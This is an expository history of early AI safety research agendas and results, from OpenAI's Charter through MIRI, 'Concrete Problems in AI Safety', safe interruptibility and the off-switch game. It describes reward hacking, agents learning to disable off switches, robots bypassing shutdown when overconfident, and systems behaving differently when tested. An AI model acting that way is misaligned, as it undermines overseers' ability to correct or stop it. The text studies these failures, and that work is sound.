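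The Charter's "Long-term safety" section commits OpenAI to doing safety research and getting other laboratories to use it. OpenAI also worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. In the Charter's most unusual promise, it therefore said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

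The promise followed from an email Brockman had sent Musk that January. He wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should make clear it would not destroy the world in a race to the finish. He also said OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If rivals believed the promise, it could do some good before AGI was near, because a laboratory that took safety seriously might gain OpenAI's help and lose a competitor. The promise also revived Hassabis's hope that the best developers would work as one team, although they would now join forces at the end instead of the beginning. Such cooperation fits badly with the idea that many equal AIs keep one another in check.

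But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared the right values, was careful enough and had better than even odds of success, while the rival would have strong commercial reasons to hide its progress. The promise also covers only a project that comes close to succeeding "before we do". If OpenAI put a competitor's chances at 60% and its own at 65%, it could reasonably keep competing, and most laboratories probably overestimate their own chances. The promise does not apply to a reckless rival, even though a race against one would be the most dangerous.

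Under the heading "Technical leadership", however, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough. The argument has some merit, since few people would have listened to a laboratory that built nothing. But every laboratory can use the same reasoning to justify keeping up with the others, which can start a race.

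Under "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI promised to work with other institutions and made its position on openness public. It still published most of its research, but it expected to publish less in future because of "safety and security concerns", and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This position is close to Bostrom's distinction and matches what Sutskever had told Musk 27 months earlier, although OpenAI left out his remark about recruitment.

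### What could enforce it

OpenAI's board had the clearest power to enforce the Charter, because it could dismiss the president and overrule any decision. But nobody outside the board could make the directors act, and The Economist described the board as "answerable only to itself".

State attorneys general supervise charities and could in principle sue one that abandoned its purpose. They would look first to the purpose stated in the certificate of incorporation, which for OpenAI concerned AI technology that benefits the public. They could argue from this that OpenAI must not enrich its founders, but a duty to help a competitor would be much harder to derive. When the authorities intervened in 2025, they relied on formal documents. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) records a provision in the certificate of OpenAI's commercial company that requires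 its board to consider only the mission in matters of safety and security.

A rival laboratory would have had no contract to rely on, because OpenAI had left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". Employees could object, as Brockman and Sutskever had done in 2017, or leave. Journalists could embarrass the company. These pressures can work, but only while people remember the promise and can tell whether it applies yet.

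After taking on investors, OpenAI still cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of a structure that kept its incentives in line with a good outcome. In 2025, *Not For Private Gain* listed the clause among the safeguards at stake in OpenAI's proposed restructuring and marked the clause's future "unknown".

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, neither repeated nor withdrew the promise. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The omission does not strictly cancel the promise, but Altman's wording would let OpenAI collaborate with a safer rival while still competing with it.

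## From mathematical foundations to machine learning: the research agendas of 2014 to 2016

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI made their safety promises without having to explain what safety researchers would do. Others tried to explain this by publishing research agendas, which list the problems a group proposes to work on and give its reasons. The Future of Life Institute's priorities document was the broadest. Of two narrower agendas, MIRI's started from the mathematics of ideal reasoning, while one by a group from Google, OpenAI and two universities started from the machine learning systems that companies were already building.

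### MIRI's three challenges

MIRI released its agenda on 23 December 2014. Its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers on subjects from corrigibility to decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to specify good goals for a superintelligent agent, how to make sure it helps its programmers correct their mistakes, and how to build an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all.

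Specifying good goals is hard because a capable system may reach a goal by means its makers never considered. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a superintelligence that sets out to cure cancer and kidnaps people as test subjects. It might do this even if it understood that nobody wanted it to, just as people use contraceptives even though they know that sex evolved to be pleasurable because it leads to reproduction. Their agenda therefore favoured systems that learn values from examples, but examples can be ambiguous. If trainers label scenes of happy people "good" and scenes of suffering people "bad", the simplest rule that fits may favour mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. A safe learner would have to notice such ambiguities and ask for clarification.

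The programmers will still get something wrong, so the agent also has to be corrigible. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that a penalty for deception would work, because an agent with a reason to deceive would look for tricks that the definition of deception didn't cover. They wanted agents that had no reason to deceive, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to define this property properly.

Most of the agenda concerns reliable agents, because Soares and Fallenstein saw the most questions they could already work on in that area. One topic was how an agent should model a world that contains it. Standard theory places the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, where it receives observations and sends back actions. But a real robot is part of the office it cleans and can tamper with its own camera. The agents that score best by the standard measure are likely to be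 those that seize control of their own observations.

Another topic was decision theory, the study of what makes one action better than another. Suppose the cleaning robot plays a game against an exact copy of itself, and neither can see the other's move. If both cooperate, each gets two points. If both defect, each gets one. If only one defects, it gets three points and the other gets none. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, so defecting gains a point whatever the copy does. Both robots therefore defect and get one point each. But identical programs in identical positions make the same move, so the only possible results are two points each or one point each, and the standard reasoning leads to the worse one. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that could handle this case and harder ones, such as a game against an opponent that makes the same move only 98% of the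 time.

The agenda also covers how Gödel's theorem hinders a machine that tries to prove its successor safe. Because the successor is meant to be cleverer, the machine cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds.

### Betting on the digits of pi

The problem on which MIRI made the most progress was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Anyone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly put the chance at 10%, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this:

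- If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, or Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
- In logic, anything implies a true statement. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7.
- A perfect reasoner is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so it must be equally certain that the digit is a 7.

If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must, by the same argument, be certain that it is not. The theory describes a reasoner that has already worked out every consequence of what it knows. I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, had recognised the problem by 1950.

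Logical uncertainty matters for safety because no real machine can work out every consequence of what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein used the example of a box containing a very complicated contraption, where a ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone may have the full blueprint and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Similarly, a machine deciding whether to run a new version of its own code has the code but cannot trace every step in advance.

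*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treated a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a 30% chance of being true and will buy or sell at that price. A slow process settles the bets by proving theorems one after another.

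Suppose the reasoner prices a share in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one digit after another. A trader that sells these shares collects 30 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. By staking only a little at a time, the trader can cap its possible losses while its winnings grow without limit. The criterion proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues rules out any such trader whose strategy a computer can calculate reasonably quickly. A reasoner that meets the criterion must move its price towards 10 cents, unless there is some quick way to predict the digits.

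Their main result is an algorithm that meets this criterion. They also proved that any reasoner that meets it has many other good properties. Its beliefs become logically consistent in the long run. It learns patterns well before anyone proves them. For example, if a program only produces outputs in a certain range, the reasoner comes to expect this without running the program every time. It also forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and trusts its future judgement more than its present judgement, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

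The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, called *Logical Induction* a "major 130-page paper" on a question that readers of his blog kept raising. Garrabrant and colleagues described the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that might take. It also does not choose actions, so it could not control a robot. The paper was a substantial mathematical success, but it did not make any existing machine safer.

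### Why MIRI started with theory

MIRI did not expect anyone to run these algorithms. Its case for theory began with the limits of testing. In 2002 the researchers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the program's solutions used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would never have discovered this if they had tested the design on a simulated board without radio waves. A superintelligence would presumably find stranger solutions, and some might appear only after testing had ended. MIRI therefore wanted to understand why a system should be expected to work, in addition to testing it.

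*MIRI's Approach*, an essay from one of the institute's fundraising drives, explains how the institute chose problems. Researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve if the task were much easier. In one example, they have a computer the size of Jupiter and the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Programmers know in principle how to maximise a score with unlimited computing power. The program would try every possible program as an explanation of where the score comes from, keep the ones that fit the evidence, and choose the actions that they predict will score highest. To maximise diamond instead of a score, the machine would need a model of the world in which it could find carbon atoms, and it would have to go on finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power.

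The essay's best analogy is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching every possible line of play. No computer can finish that search, but practical chess programs approximate it, including the one that beat the world champion in the 1990s. MIRI hoped to produce a similar theoretical description for general intelligence.

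The analogy is weaker for deep learning. Chess programmers knew what they were approximating and where they had simplified it, but a perfect theory of reasoning would not by itself be enough to tell whether a trained network came close to it.

An early reader raised a related doubt in a comment on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda*. The reader did not think anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machine intelligence existed, and expected safety and capability to develop together. Soares and Fallenstein had accepted that their work might prove irrelevant, but they thought that making no preparations was much riskier. The agenda's distance from mainstream AI was partly deliberate, because they had picked subjects that ordinary AI research was likely to neglect and left out program verification, which plenty of people already worked on. Rice and Manheim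 (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still counted this line of research among the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published on 21 June 2016, was the main statement of the approach that started from machine learning. It was written by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group; John Schulman of OpenAI; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Christiano had attended MIRI's first research workshop, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported his part of the work.

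Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents. An accident, in their sense, happens when a designer has some objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong:

- The designer writes down the wrong objective, so even a perfect learner would do harm. This leads to side effects and reward hacking.
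- The designer knows the right objective, or at least how to judge it, but can't afford to check it often. The system has to guess from a few samples, which is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective is right, but the system does harm because it has learned too little or learned from unsuitable data. This can happen while it is still exploring, or when its surroundings differ from those in which it trained.

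They illustrated all five problems with a robot that cleans an office.

#### Side effects

A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase is in the way. If its reward depends only on moving the box, it will knock the vase over whenever that is faster. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but that would not cover the walls, sockets and many other things the robot could damage.

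Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. Let R(s) be the ordinary reward when the office is in state s, let s₀ be the state in which the robot found it, and let d(s, s₀) measure how far apart the two are. The penalised reward can then be written as

R′(s) = R(s) − λ · d(s, s₀)

where λ sets how heavily changes count. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, minus one for every minute it takes. The straight route takes two minutes and breaks the vase, for 8 points. The way round takes three minutes, for 7 points, so without a penalty the robot goes straight. Now let d be the number of objects that have changed, and let λ be 2. The straight route changes the box and the vase and scores 8 − 4 = 4. The way round changes only the box and scores 7 − 2 = 5, so the robot spares the vase, although nobody mentioned vases. If λ is 8, however, even the way round scores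 −1, and the robot does best by staying where it is.

Amodei and colleagues called this version "very naive". If a colleague leaves a cup on a desk, the office no longer matches s₀, and the robot has a reason to take the cup away. It would resist changes that other people make as well as avoiding its own. A better comparison is with n, the state the office would now be in if the robot had done nothing:

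R′(s) = R(s) − λ · d(s, n)

The cup would be there either way, so it no longer counts against the robot. But doing nothing can be harmful, such as when a robot stops suddenly while holding something heavy. Much also depends on how d measures change, since a spinning fan could count as a constant part of the room or as something that is always changing.

As an experiment, they proposed a toy world in which an agent moves a block past a collection of vases, with a new random layout every time. The test is whether a penalised agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to. Researchers did build tests of this kind, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, describes one from a set called the AI Safety Gridworlds, in which an agent must get from one place to another without changing its world irreversibly.

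#### Reward hacking

The standard example of a system that follows its rule without doing its job is a cleaning robot that faces a white wall so that it sees no dirt. In Amodei and colleagues' version, the robot closes its eyes. They argued that such failures have common causes and are therefore a proper subject for research, not just the mistakes of careless designers.

One cause is that a useful measure may stop being useful once a system optimizes strongly for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. An office robot that uses more bleach has usually cleaned more, but if its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it can pour the bottle down the drain. Another cause is that a reward always exists physically somewhere, in a sensor or a chip, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with it. If a person hands out the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that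 person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested ten possible remedies for reward hacking, including trip wires. Engineers deliberately leave a weakness, such as an unprotected file that contains the robot's score, and stop the robot if it touches the file. This reveals reward hacking but doesn't cure it, and a sufficiently capable robot might recognise the trap, leave it alone and hack its reward in a less obvious way. The paper also proposed experiments with richer versions of the "delusion box", a simulated device that lets an agent distort its own observations so that it appears to be doing well. Researchers could then look for training methods that produce agents which ignore the box and do the task.

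#### Scalable oversight

The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could ask everyone in the building about every object, but nobody would want a robot that did that. Its owner wants a result that would still look good after a few hours of careful inspection, but nobody can spend hours inspecting each of the thousands of attempts that training requires.

Amodei and colleagues proposed that the agent should see its true reward only occasionally and learn to predict it the rest of the time. A cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide to what a thorough inspection would find, and later that visible dirt is a guide that's easier to check. It would also have to learn when these guides fail. A robot trained on thorough inspections would have little reason to sweep a mess under the rug, because that would please the owner at first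 but wouldn't improve the inspection score.

The proposed experiment was simple. Researchers would reveal the reward in a random 10% of an agent's attempts at a standard exercise, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and see whether the agent learned almost as fast as usual. They would then try Atari games.

#### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error can make mistakes that are permanent. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers usually guard against particular disasters in advance, such as by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when they can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

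Safe exploration was already the most studied of the five problems, and Amodei and colleagues mainly summarised earlier work. One remedy is to let the agent explore freely only where even its worst action is recoverable. A small helicopter flying high can try almost anything, because somebody has time to rescue it. Amodei and colleagues also proposed a set of toy worlds with many kinds of trap. The traps should follow enough of a pattern that a capable agent could predict them, but vary enough that it could not memorise them.

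#### Distributional shift

A robot trained in a factory may bring harsh chemicals into an office, or wash a dog with soap the first time it meets one. A system's training distribution is the range of situations in which it was trained, and a distributional shift is a change in that range. The resulting mistakes are harmful, and systems also tend to make them confidently. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a system that often does well in new surroundings and can detect when it is doing badly.

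A statistical remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new place. If p₀(x) is how often scene x occurred in training and p\*(x) is how often it occurs in the office, each example gets the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x). If dogs appear in 1% of training scenes and 20% of office scenes, each training scene with a dog counts 20 times. The method cannot help if the training contained no dogs, because there are no examples to weight. It also assumes that the right response to a given scene is the same in both places, which is false if a stain calls for acid on a factory floor and soapy water on a carpet. Amodei and colleagues warned that engineers cannot test this assumption in advance, so the system might fail without anyone noticing.

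One proposed experiment was to train a speech recogniser on a standard collection of recordings and then test it on noisy or accented speech. The recogniser could make mistakes, but when it reported 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time.

#### The same problems in 2025 and 2026

None of the five problems has a general solution. Side effects became a common problem once people began running AI agents on their own computers, where agents have deleted files and databases that nobody asked them to touch. Reward hacking is familiar to anyone who trains coding models, which sometimes pass a test by rewriting it. Oversight has become harder because agents produce more work than people can read, and developers increasingly use other models to check it. Developers mostly confine exploration to simulated or sealed-off environments, so safety depends on how well those environments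 are sealed off. Speech recognisers cope far better with noise and accents than they did in 2016, but a new kind of distributional shift has appeared because models can often tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

### Why machine learning researchers took it up

Amodei explained his motives that August in a conversation with the risk researcher Seth Baum, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He had noticed that speech recognisers that worked very well on clear American English did terribly with accents or background noise. At Google he saw the company's photo software label Black people as gorillas, which he attributed partly to training data that contained mostly white people. He found a fair amount of research on such failures, but it was scattered among specialists who had little contact with one another. He also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them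 thought-provoking, but he wanted to focus on systems that people could build now or within a few years.

The paper suited people who shared that preference. It used the ordinary vocabulary of machine learning, such as objective functions and training data, and proposed experiments that a graduate student could start on. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) acknowledged that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet. Andrew Ng had raised the same doubt in 2015 while at Baidu, where Amodei had also worked. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". He presented the five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems.

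Researchers could therefore take part without believing in superintelligence, just as they could sign the open letter without believing in it. Amodei told Baum that even Oren Etzioni, who had publicly dismissed long-term fears, had praised the paper in the press: "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought much of Etzioni's earlier scepticism had been about vagueness. He was describing the reception of his own paper two months after it appeared, so this is early and partial evidence. But the five problems lasted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls the paper a landmark, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which is partly a critique, calls the list a commonly cited taxonomy.

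### What the paper left out

People who worried about superintelligence could reply that a superhuman system is a harder case than a cleaning robot. A weak system that hacks its reward is easy to catch and retrain, but a superhuman one might understand its overseers well enough to hide the fault. Some of the remedies work only while the system fails to see through them, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this limit for trip wires.

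Amodei told Baum that the frightening scenarios were largely the same problems in a much more powerful system. He was glad that somebody was thinking about the extreme cases, and called his own disagreement "more tactical". He wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which researchers guess what might go wrong, test a real system, find that they were partly wrong and try again. Krakovna (2016), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, took a similar view and judged the problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety.

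Amodei's reply makes a convincing case for testing ideas, since people who never do so have few ways to discover that they are wrong, but it gives less reason to think the results will carry over. Once a system can recognise an experiment, its behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and this is when overseers most need to know how it will behave. MIRI's researchers had been thinking about that situation, though they had no such system to test.

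A different objection is that the word "accident" leaves out a great deal of harm, including deliberate misuse, and places the fault in the technical design rather than in the company that released the system or the society that uses it. Amodei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related subjects, and wrote that research on them had "both urgency and great promise". Amodei added in the interview that research depends on specialisation, and that he had never met anyone who thought only one of these issues mattered.

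This is a fair defence against the charge of ignoring misuse, because one paper cannot cover everything. It is a weaker defence for leaving out social causes, which cannot always be separated from the accidents themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for what the original definitions missed. For example, distributional shift explains how the photo software's classifier went wrong, but not why the company released the software without finding the fault first. Later researchers took a broader view of the field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that includes monitoring and the effects of AI on larger systems.

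### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI responded on 27 July 2016, five weeks after "Concrete Problems", by announcing a second agenda, on which it planned to spend about half its research time. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that the new agenda was meant for a future in which advanced AI arrived fairly soon and developed fairly directly from existing machine learning. The older agenda, which MIRI renamed "agent foundations", made fewer assumptions about when or how AGI would arrive.

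*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight topics, several of which closely resembled the five concrete problems. "Impact measures" were penalties on side effects, and "informed oversight" was the question of how to train a system to help people judge its work. "Inductive ambiguity identification" overlapped heavily with distributional shift. The paper illustrated it with an old parable about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The photographs showed all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather. A better system would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask people how to classify one.

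Other topics had no close counterpart in the Google-led paper. A system with "conservative concepts" errs on the safe side without asking. For example, a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty should assume that the cat is not food. "Mild optimization" means pursuing a goal without trying too hard. A mildly optimising cleaner would stop when the office was clean enough, instead of using every available resource to make it slightly cleaner.

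The two groups still differed in what they would accept as a solution. Taylor and colleagues considered a method unsatisfactory in the long run if it depended on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, which rules out most trip wires. They had in mind guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. They also pointed out that greater ability can make things worse. For example, a system that is better at a video game is more likely to find a glitch that gives a high score, and so less likely to play the game its programmers cared about.

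According to MIRI, agent foundations started with the least understood long-term problems, because those would probably need the most work, while "Concrete Problems" started with the long-term problems that best applied to existing systems, because those were easiest to connect with AI researchers' existing work. Both are sensible ways to choose where to begin, and Taylor and colleagues considered both agendas valuable. The most capable systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, not programs derived from a theory of ideal reasoning, which supports one assumption behind the machine learning agendas. MIRI was also right to worry that people would build powerful systems without understanding why they worked.

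Researchers could use the results without choosing a side. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an agenda on training agents to follow their users' intentions, names all three earlier agendas among the work it builds on.

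## Early results on interruption and shutdown, 2016 to 2017

Shutdown was one of the first problems on these agendas to produce theorems. In 2016 and 2017, researchers at DeepMind, FHI and Berkeley found two ways to keep an agent from resisting being switched off. One makes the agent's learning ignore interruptions, and the other gives the agent an incentive to allow them. Both depend on assumptions that a real system could easily violate.

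### How an agent can learn to avoid being stopped

Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it can foresee what shutdown would do to its plans, but a learning agent can end up resisting without foreseeing anything. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a June 2016 conference paper by Orseau and Armstrong, described a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

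Worse, the same process could teach the robot to disable its off switch, even if it did not know what a switch is. If it once broke the switch by accident, its later trips would earn 1 instead of 0.5, and trial and error would reinforce whatever it had done to the switch.

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a researcher at DeepMind, assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward function, so their problem differs from reward hacking. They asked only how to stop the interruptions from distorting what the agent learns.

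### Safe interruptibility

They first treated an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. When somebody presses the button, a substitute policy such as "stop moving" takes over. The learning algorithm then processes the stop as if the agent had chosen it.

Under their definition, an agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to behave in the way that would be best if it were never interrupted again, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever policy takes over during them. Such an agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

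An agent that people stop every time it approaches a place will never find out what is there. The definition therefore lets the button fail at random, which is a drawback in an emergency stop, as long as the failures become rarer and rarer. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong proved sufficient, the button can work 90% of the time on the agent's hundredth visit to a situation and 99% of the time on its ten-thousandth.

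Whether an agent meets the definition depends on a small detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), which say how much reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r just received and the value of the next situation s′, which a factor γ below 1 discounts because it comes later:

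Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) among the actions available next)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose the warehouse robot goes outside and someone forces it to return without a box. Q-learning lowers its estimate for returning empty-handed, which is a poor action anyway. Its estimate for going outside depends on the best action the robot could take there, which is still to fetch a box, so the interruption doesn't lower it. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took next, so every forced return lowers its estimate for going outside.

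The proof that Sarsa fails uses an even simpler world. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 a step, or move somewhere that gives 1 a step but where people can force it to take an action that gives no reward. If each reward counts half as much as the one before it, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time, so Sarsa learns to stay away. A modified version of the algorithm fixes this by updating its table after an interruption with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

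The theorem about Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from any other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every situation for ever. A robot that can break a vase or fall down the stairs doesn't meet these assumptions, because it can't get back to where it was. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't cover the robot's behaviour in its first week. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that no computer could run, but that would learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offered this result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

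"Safely Interruptible Agents" left two questions open. One was whether its approach works for methods that adjust a policy directly instead of keeping a table of estimates, which include most of the reinforcement learning now used on language models. The other was how to handle scheduled interruptions. A robot switched off at 2 a.m. every night should first put down what it is carrying, but it won't if it has learned to ignore interruptions.

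The work, which newspapers called Google's "big red button", showed that some ordinary algorithms do not learn to resist being interrupted. This was the achievement, since the button itself is easy to install. But these algorithms do not learn to keep the button working either, because an agent that takes no account of its button has no reason to protect it.

### Learning what a person wants by working with them

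Researchers at Berkeley started instead from uncertainty about the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers a reward function from what somebody does, assuming that they act well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using it to align a robot. First, a robot that watches its owner every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but the method could lead it to want coffee itself. Second, an owner who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare beans are.

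Their alternative is a game played by a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, without anyone having to program either behaviour.

In their example, a person and a robot make staples and paperclips. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot can infer that she values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

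### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then applied this idea to shutdown. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, and it doesn't know U. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

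E[ ] denotes an average weighted by probability. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so a robot deciding alone can get the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). A perfectly rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to that person is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so deferring is on average at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to a well-known result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. Here the information is the person's decision, which tells the robot whether the action is any good.

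For example, an action might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a rational person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by leaving its switch alone, whereas earlier work on corrigibility had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. This robot gains because it treats a press of the switch as evidence about whether its action is good. If lightning disabled the robot half the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only 1, compared with 2 for acting at once.

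People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

which is more than 2 only while p is below 0.4. Above that, the robot does better to bypass the switch. With equal stakes on both sides, as here, the rule is that a robot which expects the action to be good defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that was 99% sure would defer only to somebody who erred less than 1% of the time.

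People sometimes would not want a robot to let itself be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. But a robot's willingness to be switched off declines as it becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified. Designers can't solve this by making the robot very unsure, because then it doesn't know which actions are worth proposing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between a robot that resists correction and one that is too inefficient to be useful.

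The game is simplified, with only one round and with the person as the robot's only source of information about U. A robot that could learn about U in some other way might first disable its switch, then learn about U and decide for itself. Thorstad (2026) still counts the approach as one of the standard solutions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

### What if the robot's model is wrong?

The theorem also assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things. Two papers in 2017 examined what happens when this assumption fails, and they reached different conclusions.

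*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, May 2017) extended the game to a long series of orders. It first argued that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that works out what she wants and acts on it will do better on average than one that always obeys, provided its model of her is correct. As the robot learns what she wants, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

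If the model is wrong, the advantage can turn into a loss. In the simulations, each action had several features that the person might care about. A robot that didn't know about some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, which is a much safer mistake.

Milli and colleagues therefore proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys, say, its first ten orders while checking whether its own model would have led it to take the same actions. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

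In September 2017, Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a MIRI-supported paper, that this was not safe enough. (He revised the paper in 2018, and some accounts give that date.) An off switch is for emergencies in which everything else has failed, possibly including the robot's model of what people want.

In his example, a programmer gets a sign wrong. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases the robot's code has a plus where there should be a minus, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain, as it should be under the theory, but it expects the risky action to be better either way, so an order to shut down can't change its decision. In 5% of cases the code is wrong and the action is disastrous. Averaged over all cases, the loss of 50 comes to 2.5, which is more than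 the person can gain in all the other cases together.

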